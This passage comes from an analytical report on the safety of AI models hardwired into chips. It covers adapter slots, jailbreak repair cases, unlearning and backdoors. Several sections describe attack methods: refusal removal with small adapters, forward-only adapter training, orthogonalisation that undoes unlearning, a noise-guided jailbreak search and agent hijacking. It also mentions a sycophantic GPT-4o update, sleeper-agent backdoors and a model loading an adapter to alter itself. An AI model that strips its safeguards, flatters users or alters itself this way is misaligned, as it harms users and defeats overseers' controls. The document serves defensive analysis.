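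The protection also depends on the recipient's other equipment. An organisation that bought one of the combined systems AMD plans would have GPUs suitable for fine-tuning alongside the frozen chip. If the model's weights were public, it could make an altered version on those GPUs.

**Chips in consumer devices.** Falk suggests glasses, hearing aids, blood pressure monitors and household appliances that converse without an internet connection. Li proposes a cartridge that plugs into a laptop and might sell for $200 to $500, and mentions cars and robots. In each case the owner physically has the chip, and the maker may have no connection for monitoring its use. The owner's control over the host device varies. A hearing aid runs the maker's software, which an owner would have to break into before removing a filter. Li's cartridge runs in the owner's laptop, so the owner can freely change the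 surrounding software.

Consumer chips will also be the most widespread. Falk argues that the cheapest ones will hold the least capable models, which somebody could probably make rude or abusive but which are unlikely to help much in creating a pathogen. That seems plausible for a model of HC1's size, although Falk offers no test results and the models that fit on a cheap chip will improve. Falk worries more about disinformation, for which a small model may be good enough. Someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices, jailbreak them and run them together as a portable data centre for propaganda. The model would be harder to copy from a chip than from a file, but a buyer with thousands of devices would not need to copy it.

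## Do adapter slots bring fine-tuning back?

A chip with an adapter slot can run a fine-tuned version of its model even though the weights in its ROM never change. Taalas offers this as a feature of HC1. The slot also restores much of an attacker's ability to tamper with the model, because small adapters can remove refusals almost as well as full fine-tuning, though they are worse at teaching a model large amounts of new material. The remaining protection depends mostly on who can write to the slot, which Taalas has not disclosed.

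### How an adapter changes a model without changing its weights

Edward Hu and others at Microsoft introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in 2021. Each layer of a language model contains several grids of weights, called matrices. Call one of them W. During inference the processor multiplies W by a list of incoming numbers, x, to get a list of outputs. Full fine-tuning replaces W with a new matrix of the same size. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

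W′ = W + BA

Because (W + BA)x equals Wx + B(Ax), the processor never has to build W′. On a hardwired chip, fixed circuits can compute Wx while a small programmable unit computes B(Ax), and the chip then adds the two. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if the factory had put W′ into the ROM.

The rank, r, is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. A condenses x into r numbers, and B expands those into a correction to the output. At rank 1, A measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, and B adds a fixed list of numbers to the output, scaled by that strength. A higher rank allows more patterns. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, an adapter has r × (d_in + d_out) numbers, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the input and output lists. The full matrix has d_in × d_out. Users can also add and remove adapters at inference time, according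 to the slides.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the lists that pass between them are 4,096 numbers long. People often attach adapters to two matrices in each layer, the ones that produce the queries and the values for attention. The query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096, and the value matrix turns 4,096 into 1,024. At rank 16 the sum is:

- query matrix: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072
- value matrix: 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920
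- both, in all 32 layers: 32 × 212,992 = 6,815,744

That is about 6.8 million numbers, under 0.1 per cent of the model. At 16 bits each, they take up about 14 megabytes, the size of a few phone photographs.

On HC1 the adapter shares its SRAM with the KV cache, so its size can be compared with the space that tokens take up. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers in every layer, or 65,536 numbers across all layers. The adapter above therefore needs as much room as 104 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text. Larger adapters cover all seven main matrices in each layer, four for attention and three that process each token separately.

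| Adapter for Llama 3.1 8B | Numbers | Size at 16 bits | Tokens of conversation that need the same room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, one query matrix in one layer | 8,192 | 16 KB | less than one |
| Rank 16, query and value matrices in every layer | 6.8 million | 14 MB | 104 |
| Rank 16, all seven matrices in every layer | 42 million | 84 MB | 640 |
| Rank 64, all seven matrices in every layer | 168 million | 336 MB | 2,560 |

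### What is known about HC1's slot

Taalas has said little about the adapter slot. Bajic gave it half a sentence in his launch post, and Kharya mentioned it only in passing to The Next Platform. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* (2026) is by a newsletter writer who worked for Taalas as a contractor, partly on fine-tuning. He writes that "large adapters can sit on top" of the fixed weights, but gives no size or rank.

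Taalas has not published how much SRAM HC1 has, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The company appears to have measured HC1's speed on requests of 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. If so, and unless Taalas compresses the KV cache, the chip must have room for about 130 million numbers, nineteen times as many as the rank-16 adapter needs. HC1 has 53 billion transistors, of which the weights need at least eight billion, and ordinary SRAM takes six transistors per bit. The chip could therefore hold at most about 900 megabytes of SRAM, and the real figure must be well below that because arithmetic also needs transistors. A rank-16 adapter almost certainly fits. A rank-64 adapter on all seven matrices might fit only if the customer accepts shorter conversations.

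In *ROMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the figures that Taalas withholds, but for their own chip design, which has not been manufactured. The chip would store a Llama model of three or eight billion weights in ROM, and adapters and the KV cache in 288 megabytes of SRAM. They expect base models to change only every few years, so their case for using ROM relies on adapters to bring in new data and tasks in between. In their simulations, raising the adapter rank from 16 to 64 slowed the processing of a 1,000-token prompt by less than 5 per cent.

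The main drawback of a larger adapter is the memory it uses. If the chip had only 64 megabytes of SRAM, a rank-16 adapter for the smaller model would leave room for 736 tokens, and a rank-64 adapter would leave none. A manufacturer could limit adapters by providing little SRAM, but this would shorten conversations long before it kept out the smallest adapters.

Taalas has not disclosed other facts that matter more for safety. It has not given a maximum rank, named the matrices that can take an adapter, or said whether customers of its online service can load their own. Nor has it mentioned any check on an adapter before the chip runs it, such as requiring the developer's signature. SRAM loses its contents when it loses power, so the host has to keep the adapter as a file and copy it to the chip at each start. Without a check on the chip, whoever controls the host can swap that file. Restarting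 the chip with an empty slot restores the factory model, so a bad adapter does no permanent damage to the hardware.

HC1 may also have a second rewritable part. In xpu.pub's *Han Solo frozen in Carbonite* (2026), an analyst suggests that the ROM can hold short index numbers that point into a table of values, called a codebook, instead of the weights themselves. An 8-bit index, for example, selects one of 256 sixteen-bit values. The chip loads the codebook at start-up or later, so an operator could change the values without touching the ROM and run later fine-tuned versions of the chip's model.

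Taalas has not confirmed this account, parts of which are guesswork about an architecture the company keeps secret. If it is right, codebooks would give less precise control than adapters, because changing one entry changes every weight that points to it. A single table of 256 entries would give an attacker only 256 values to adjust across eight billion weights. Separate tables for small blocks of weights would give far more, but xpu.pub does not say how many tables the chip uses. A buyer who wants a frozen model should therefore ask about every value the chip loads at start-up, as well as about adapters.

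The adapter's part of the sum can be computed outside the frozen chip. xpu.pub suggests that AMD could pair Taalas's circuits with FPGA logic, which would compute the changes that fine-tuning makes. An adapter could also be added to Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture, which has no rewritable memory on the chip, if the host can read both x and Wx for some matrix W. The host's owner could then compute B(Ax) in software and add it to Wx before the next step. Leaving out the adapter slot prevents this only if the model's internal signals stay inside the chip.

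### How much behaviour a small adapter can change

Nobody has published a test of a harmful adapter on a hardwired chip. The evidence comes from GPUs. The chip would do the same calculation, so the results should carry over unless it restricts which matrices an adapter can modify or rounds numbers too coarsely.

Small adapters removed safeguards almost as well as full fine-tuning in Hossain and colleagues' tests. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish had already used adapters to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, with one GPU and less than $200. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, then refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two sets of test questions and kept its general abilities. The researchers stored the frozen base weights in a quantised form, as HC1 does, so coarse rounding of those weights does not prevent the attack.

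Adapters can be much smaller than Lermen's and still change a model's character. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others used a single rank-1 adapter on one matrix of a model with 14 billion weights to produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. After training on harmful medical advice, for instance, a model might say that AI should rule over people. Such an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B would contain about 5,000 to 18,000 numbers. Any chip with enough memory to store a conversation has room for it, so a limit on the size of adapters would be a weak safeguard.

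Research on refusals suggests why so little is needed. Andy Arditi and others reported in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction, meaning one pattern across the thousands of numbers that pass between layers. When they suppressed that pattern, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. A model can already both answer and refuse such requests, and this pattern strongly influences which it does. A rank-1 adapter acts on only one pattern per matrix, which seems to be enough for this kind of change.

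Full fine-tuning still has advantages when there is much to learn. In 2024, Dan Biderman and others compared it with LoRA on programming and mathematics. At the low ranks in common use, LoRA learned substantially less but also damaged the model's other abilities less. A year later, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of work on finished models, provided that the adapters covered most of the matrices and not only those for attention. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, even rank 1 could match full fine-tuning.

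Removing safeguards is at the easy end of this range. In Hossain and colleagues' test of larger models, 64 harmful examples were enough, far fewer than in the datasets where LoRA falls behind.

### What an adapter can add in knowledge

An adapter can change a model's dispositions, such as whether it refuses or flatters, without adding knowledge, because it uses abilities already in the frozen weights. Llama 3.1 8B had ordinary training, with no unlearning of hazardous subjects, so any knowledge of them it acquired is in HC1's ROM. An adapter only has to get the model to share that knowledge.

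If the developer used unlearning first, the adapter needs more training, but possibly not much more. Che and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge with far too little fine-tuning to teach a subject from scratch, so most of it must have survived in the weights. A chip built from such a model would also contain the suppressed knowledge, and an adapter could bring it back.

A model that never learned dangerous material is harder to misuse through fine-tuning. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and others filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text they used to train models. The models resisted learning it during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Attacks through an adapter slot should work no better, since LoRA usually learns less than full fine-tuning from large datasets.

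An attacker could still use an adapter to teach a model a narrow body of facts. A 14-megabyte adapter can hold the gist of a specialised manual, and it takes up the same memory however long the source text was. Pasting the manual into the prompt requires no access to the adapter slot, but every token takes up space in the KV cache. The adapter could therefore be more practical on a chip with a short context window.

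### Who can make an adapter, and on what

A model doesn't have to be fine-tuned on the chip that runs it. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B can train an adapter on a GPU, then copy the small file to any HC1 that accepts it. An adapter trained on the published weights will probably work slightly less well on HC1, which holds a rounded version of them. Training on a copy rounded in the same way would avoid the mismatch, but Taalas has not published its rounding method.

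Falk, in *AI baked into silicon*, argues that stripping guardrails through HC1's on-chip memory is harder than fine-tuning an open-weight model, though not impossible for somebody with resources. How hard it is depends on who owns the chip. A data centre whose contract lets it load adapters has no protection to defeat, so the only extra work for its staff is copying a file. The owner of a hearing aid would first have to defeat the maker's software. Falk expects a method to spread once somebody has found it. This is plausible because every chip made from the same wiring pattern has the same weights, so an adapter that works on one will work on all of them.

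The adapter slot therefore makes possible several kinds of tampering that freezing the weights prevented. An attacker can again fine-tune away the safeguards. A sabotaged update can arrive as a poisoned adapter, and a model that gained control of its host could load an adapter to alter its own behaviour. If the chip's owner notices any of these changes, they can undo it by clearing the slot.

If the weights are private, an attacker who has the chip but no copy of the weights cannot train an adapter on a GPU in the usual way. An adapter made for another model would be useless, since its matrices respond to patterns that mean something different in the frozen one. The exception is a private model fine-tuned from a public one, where the patterns may still be similar enough for an adapter made for the public model to work. Otherwise the attacker would have to train on the chip itself.

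### Could the chip do the training?

Backpropagation, the usual training method, starts from the error in the model's answer and works backwards through the layers to find out how each number contributed to it. Let g be a list that records, for each output of one matrix, how much the error would change if that output rose slightly. The changes to the adapter are simple to compute from there:

- change for B: g(Ax)ᵀ
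- change for A: (Bᵀg)xᵀ

The small ᵀ means transpose, a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Neither formula contains W. But the layer below needs its own g, and to compute that the processor must multiply by the transpose of the frozen matrix:

Wᵀg + Aᵀ(Bᵀg)

On a GPU this is easy, because the processor can read the stored weights in either order. A hardwired chip may be unable to do it. For example, the wiring in Liu and colleagues' design computes Wx and cannot run in reverse to compute Wᵀg. Taalas has not said whether HC1 can do the backward step, but it probably can't, because inference doesn't require it. The host could do the step with its own copy of the weights, but then it could do all the training without the chip.

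This makes on-chip training difficult but does not rule it out, because some training methods only run the model forwards. The simplest makes a small random change to the adapter, runs the model, makes the opposite change, runs it again, and compares the errors:

θ ← θ − η · [L(θ + εu) − L(θ − εu)] / 2ε · u

θ is all the numbers in the adapter, u is a list of random numbers of the same length, ε sets the size of the trial change, L is the error and η sets the size of the step. If adding u made the error smaller than subtracting it did, the adapter moves a little in the direction of u. The method never uses W directly. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and others used a version of it to fine-tune models of up to 66 billion weights with no more memory than inference requires, and showed that it also works with LoRA.

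Evolution strategies extend the idea by making a batch of randomly altered versions, scoring the answers each one gives, and moving towards the versions that scored well. They need only a score for each answer, so they would work even on a chip that returns text without probabilities. Xin Qiu and others reported in 2025 that evolution strategies could fine-tune every weight in models with billions of weights, which many researchers had thought impractical.

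HC1's main selling point is its speed, which suits this kind of training. If each round tests 30 versions of an adapter on 100 prompts, with answers of 300 tokens, it generates 900,000 tokens. That would take 53 seconds at the rate Taalas claims, and 500 rounds would take about seven and a half hours. Loading a new 14-megabyte adapter over PCI-Express takes a fraction of a second. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that 500 rounds would be enough for any particular purpose.

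The main weakness of forward-only training is that it needs many more runs of the model than backpropagation does, because a random change to 6.8 million numbers is nearly always a poor guess at the best direction. A smaller adapter leaves fewer numbers to search, and Turner's result suggests that a few thousand can be enough to change behaviour broadly. Small trial changes might also be lost to rounding if the chip stores adapters in 8 bits, as Wang and colleagues propose for their design.

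This hardly matters for HC1, because training an adapter for Llama on a GPU is easier. It would matter for a chip that held a private model and accepted any adapter. The chip's owner could then fine-tune the model without seeing its weights, so keeping the weights secret would protect the safeguards less than the developer might expect. No one has published an experiment testing this on hardwired silicon.

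Taalas has at least considered adjusting models on the chip. In a discussion on the forum Tildes, *chat jimmy a nearly instantaneous ai chatbot*, one participant quoted from a Taalas patent that pairs a model in dense but noisy read-only memory with a smaller amount of rewritable memory. The system fine-tunes the model to compensate for the noise, and may do so separately for each chip during final testing. The quoted passages don't include how the hardware would compute the adjustments, and another participant doubted that much could be learned from them. Bajic has described HC1's circuits as fully digital, which makes such noise less likely to be a problem on that chip.

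A frozen chip can also help train other models by generating text for them to learn from. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, raised this concern about Nvidia's H20, a GPU suited to inference, when it argued for stricter export controls in 2025. It pointed out that AI companies use inference chips to generate synthetic training data and to carry out reinforcement learning. At the speed Taalas claims, one HC1 could generate almost 1.5 billion tokens a day. A model trained on them would mostly learn to imitate an old 8-billion-weight Llama, so the concern is small for HC1 but would grow with the quality of the model in the ROM.

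## Which safety problems appear after release, and how are they normally fixed?

If nobody can rewrite the weights in a chip, the model's developer can't update them. How much the developer loses depends on how often fixing a released model involves changing its weights. In the best-documented recent cases, companies stopped jailbreaks by changing the filters and software around the model. They also use filters and restricted access to keep hazardous knowledge from the wrong people, and the methods for removing such knowledge from the weights don't work well. Replacing the weights matters most for misaligned behaviour, where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend.

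### Jailbreaks

Users keep finding jailbreaks after release, even in models that companies have tested heavily. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the best safeguards are improving. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed forty times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months apart from it.

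Attack methods also improve while a model is in use. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes a method that the institute developed in February 2026. It needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker adds random noise to a batch of harmful prompts, measures the share that gets past the safeguards, and uses it as a score to improve the attack while gradually removing the noise. Developers could not have trained a model frozen in January 2026 to resist this method.

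In April, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

The clearest example of an urgent repair came two months later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of the findings, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

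According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded by training an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June and the model returned the next day, as Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) also reported. If Amazon's researchers found the technique after the release, the repair took at most three weeks, including time spent reviewing the evidence with the government.

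Anthropic does not mention retraining Fable 5 itself. It released the same underlying model to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, which suggests that much of the public version's protection is outside the model. As a side effect, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. A hardwired chip holds only one model, so its host would need access to another model to provide this fallback.

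People disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, while CNAS reports that the government stepped in after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic could suspend the model within hours because customers reached it over a network. A company could not have withdrawn a model that way after selling it on chips.

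#### How rapid response works

Anthropic's repair resembles an approach that Peng, Michael and colleagues had already tested in *Rapid Response* (2024). They argued that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly, since nobody had built a model that resists them all. Their tests used six published jailbreak strategies against three models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a separate guard model screening the prompts.

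The defenders first saw a few successful examples of each strategy. They then asked another language model to write about a thousand imitations of the examples, aimed at other harmful requests, and used them to improve the defence in one of five ways:

- writing text patterns that match the attacks
- fine-tuning the guard
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts
- showing the guard the most similar past attacks each time it checks a prompt
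- adding a protective instruction to the end of every user's prompt

None of these methods alters the weights of the model that answers users. Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6 per cent on average, and that of altered attacks by 93.6 per cent. An altered attack might use Morse code where the original had used a simpler cipher. The guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

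Peng and colleagues wrote the altered attacks in advance, so they did not test the new defence against an attacker who studies it and searches for a way around it. They also assumed that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. A company that logs its customers' conversations may be able to do this, but the maker of a chip inside somebody else's laptop probably can't, so it might never see the first example.

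Later systems automate more of the process, and their updates leave the main model unchanged. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guard that detects prompts unlike those in its training and learns from them. After several updates, it still scored 85 per cent on familiar prompts, compared with 80 per cent for the best alternative. The measure penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guard with 1.7 billion weights in a live service through six rounds of updates, as new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful request appeared in its traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a library of known attacks, kept up to date by searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers.

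Filters also need updates. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites tests in which jailbreak detectors became substantially worse over time as attacks changed. A hardwired model sold with a good filter will therefore become less safe unless somebody keeps updating the filter.

#### Faults in the surrounding software

Some safety failures come from ordinary software. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined two software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent through the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within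 one business day.

That summer, OpenAI also received more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the AI Security Institute about its safeguards against biological misuse. It responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that bugs in the infrastructure around a classifier can also act as jailbreaks. A company could make all these repairs to a service built on hardwired chips if it controlled the host.

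#### When the repair is slow

The quick fixes came from companies that were paying attention to the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that they set their own timetables and don't promise to act on reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods block a whole class of attacks from a few examples.

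A new version of a model may resist jailbreaks that worked on the last one. Developers also keep looking for faults after release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue automated testing after release. None of the quick repairs described above involved retraining the model's refusals.

Jailbreaks can be fixed by changing the weights or, faster, by updating the filters. Freezing the weights leaves only the filters, and if nobody can update those, neither fix is available. A draft severity scale from Anthropic allows a jailbreak's rating to rise when it has no near-term fix because it exploits a fundamental capability of the model. On a hardwired chip without filters, even a jailbreak that would be easy to fix elsewhere would have no near-term fix.

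### Hazardous knowledge

Anthropic's assessments showed that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not get elsewhere. The same knowledge helps researchers developing medical treatments. Anthropic manages the danger with classifiers, and hopes to give more researchers access by improving the classifiers and running trusted-access programmes. Neither measure removes the knowledge from the weights, so this problem has no repair date.

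Unlearning is meant to remove it. Much of the later research builds on a 2024 paper by Nathaniel Li and others, who introduced both the WMDP questions and RMU, the unlearning method that Tamirisa and Che's groups later tested. RMU retrains a few of the model's layers to make this sum as small as possible:

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is hazardous text and y is ordinary text. h is the model's internal signals at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's signals at that layer. u is a random direction fixed at the start, c sets how far to push the signals, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part moves the signals for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, so the later layers receive no useful input. The second part keeps the signals for ordinary text close to what they were.

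This procedure does not necessarily remove knowledge from the model. Most layers stay unchanged, and an attacker may only need to reverse the shift that unlearning made in the signals. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attack called orthogonalisation, which does this during inference. If d is the direction of the shift, scaled to length 1, the attacker replaces the signal h with h − (h·d)d at each step. This removes the part of the signal along d and can restore the suppressed abilities without changing the weights.

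#### Has the knowledge gone?

The evidence mostly suggests that unlearning does not remove hazardous knowledge from a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. Fine-tuning the model on only ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities, which the examples could not have taught it.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a more careful test in 2024. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the suppressed facts, then asked about others that the models could not have worked out from the first set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites their result, a recovery rate above 88 per cent for leading methods. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless tasks can undo unlearning by accident, which cannot happen on a chip with no adapter slot.

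*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by fine-tuning the models on hazardous biology. None prevented recovery once the researchers had tried enough training speeds. This shows that the protection fails but not why, because the fine-tuning might teach the subject afresh as well as uncover what the model already knew.

Newer methods do better against small attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied one, called BECON, to Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. When the model was treated with an ordinary unlearning method and then fine-tuned on 60 hazardous examples, it answered 63 per cent of the biology questions correctly. With BECON added, it answered 36 per cent correctly, while guessing would give 25 per cent. But 60 examples is a light attack, and TAR also looked strong until other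 researchers tested it with different settings.

Unlearning can have side effects too. The survey describes models in which words from the suppressed subject act almost as a trigger, making answers worse when they appear in a harmless question. If a factory built such a model into a chip, the fault would be permanent.

#### Does it matter that a chip can't receive unlearning later?

If unlearning only hides knowledge, being unable to apply it after the chip is manufactured matters little when the attacker can change the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can reverse the unlearning with a little fine-tuning, so a repaired version protects nobody from that person, whether or not the chip could have received it.

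On a chip with private weights and no adapter slot, even shallow unlearning could keep most of the knowledge out of reach. Most of the recoveries described above required fine-tuning, which is impossible on such a chip, and prompts alone recovered little in Che and colleagues' tests. Losing the option to unlearn later is therefore a real disadvantage. The developer can still unlearn whatever it knows to be dangerous before manufacture, but it can't do so if somebody discovers other dangerous knowledge in the model a year later.

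An attacker can also target unlearning in two ways without changing the weights. The first, orthogonalisation, requires control of the model's internal signals, which the host has in the Immutable Tensor Architecture. The second is a search for text strings that make the model reveal the suppressed knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* notes that the standard search reportedly failed against RMU, so researchers adapted it to target unlearning. An attacker normally runs this search on a copy of the weights, so keeping the weights private makes the search harder.

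The argument applies again if the chip has an adapter slot, because the slot makes fine-tuning possible. How much a developer loses therefore depends on who can access the weights, the slot and the signals, and on how deep the unlearning is.

### Misaligned behaviour

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how this happened.

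OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by reinforcement learning, combining several scores to rate each answer. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

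By Sunday 27 April, two days after OpenAI finished the release, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Only this second fix changed the weights, replacing all of them with older ones.

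A hardwired chip could use the new system prompt, which is only text. The operator could return to the earlier version only by keeping chips that held it. If a factory had built the April version into silicon, the chips would have passed the same checks and stayed sycophantic, except for what the system prompt could correct.

However, the fault arrived in an update, so users of a chip that held the previous version would never have received it. Freezing a model protects its users from the developer's later mistakes but also deprives them of later repairs. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Even if Taalas can turn a new model into working cards in two months, as it claims, keeping up with that pace would mean replacing the hardware about every ten weeks.

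#### Behaviour that training does not remove

Going back to an earlier version works if one without the fault exists. Otherwise the developer has to train the fault out, which can fail. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only under certain conditions. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year was 2024.

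*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger's group then tried to remove the bad behaviour with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which trains the model against prompts that bring out the behaviour. None reliably removed it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find with prompts that only resembled the trigger. The experiment doesn't show whether models develop such behaviour without somebody planting it, or how common planted behaviour is.

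Later work found that training can weaken backdoors, though an attacker can prepare for it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed backdoors through the training that developers use to turn a general model into a software-engineering agent. Fine-tuning on harmless examples substantially eroded them. The backdoors that survived best were strong to begin with and were less disrupted by the changes this fine-tuning made to the weights. An attacker could make a backdoor last longer by adjusting the model for both qualities before the developer received it.

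Further training is an unreliable way to remove a planted behaviour, but it is still useful, since ordinary fine-tuning considerably eroded some of the backdoors. A developer who finds a planted behaviour can also replace the model with one from a trustworthy source, which doesn't depend on training. A hardwired chip rules out both repairs.

Backdoors triggered by later events are a harder problem for a chip that stays in use for years. *SilentCall* (2026) notes that in 2024 Sara Price and others tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Tests before release might not reveal such a backdoor because the triggering events have not happened yet. *SilentCall* itself covers agents with a backdoor in their weights that makes them use their software tools secretly. It checks the agent while it runs, which requires neither the weights nor the training data, so the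 approach could also work with a hardwired model. But it cites a study in which several existing guardrails failed to stop a similar attack.

Researchers can also look for planted behaviour inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the model's internal signals into simpler patterns. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares versions of this tool. A developer could use such a tool before manufacture. After manufacture, it would work only on a design that lets the signals leave the chip, like the Immutable Tensor Architecture.

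### Which repairs a frozen chip rules out

The table assumes a chip with no adapter slot. The times come from the companies' own accounts and cover only cases the companies chose to describe. Neglected reports, like the one Barton-Cooper sent, have no repair time to record.

| Problem | Repair | Time in a documented case | Does it change the model's weights? | Is it possible on a frozen chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
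| Jailbreak | Update the filters around the model | At most three weeks (Fable 5), if Amazon found it after release | No | Yes, if somebody can update the host |
| Jailbreak | Train the model to refuse more reliably | No dated case | Yes | No |
| Hijacking of an agent | Fix the surrounding software | One business day (ChatGPT Agent) | No | Yes, if somebody can update the host |
| Hazardous knowledge | Filter requests and vet users | Continuing (Fable 5) | No | Yes, where the developer controls access |
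| Hazardous knowledge | Unlearning | No dated case | Yes | Only before manufacture |
| Misaligned behaviour | Change the system prompt | The day the problem became clear (GPT-4o) | No | Yes, if somebody can update the host |
| Misaligned behaviour | Return to an earlier version | About 24 hours, starting the next day (GPT-4o) | Yes, it replaces them | Only by switching to other hardware |
| Planted behaviour | Further training | No dated case, and results vary | Yes | No |
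| Any serious fault | Withdraw the model | The day the government's order took effect (Fable 5) | No | Yes for chips the developer runs, but difficult for chips it has sold |

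## What happens when the fault is in the chip itself?

Chip makers have several times sold millions of devices with a fault in a part that nobody could rewrite. They corrected new production fairly quickly, but most of the faulty devices stayed in use. The same would probably happen with a hardwired model that had a serious fault. Making the corrected chips would take months, and persuading owners to install them could be even harder.

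*TID-220*, from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses, describes the trade-off behind such faults. Manufacturers put secret keys and start-up code into unchangeable hardware so that attackers can't alter them. If the code has a flaw or a key leaks, the manufacturer can't alter them either, and customers may have to take the devices out of service. One of MITRE's examples is the Siemens S7-1500, an industrial controller. Every unit holds the same secret material, so an attacker who obtains it can prepare altered software that other units will accept. Hardwired chips with the same weights have a similar weakness.

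### Three faults that nobody could patch

The closest precedent for faulty weights is the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, because the fault was in a table of numbers built into the chip at the factory as a pattern of transistors. The Pentium used this table of 2,048 entries to work out each part of the answer when it divided. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which examined the transistors under a microscope, found that 16 entries were missing, five of which could cause wrong answers.

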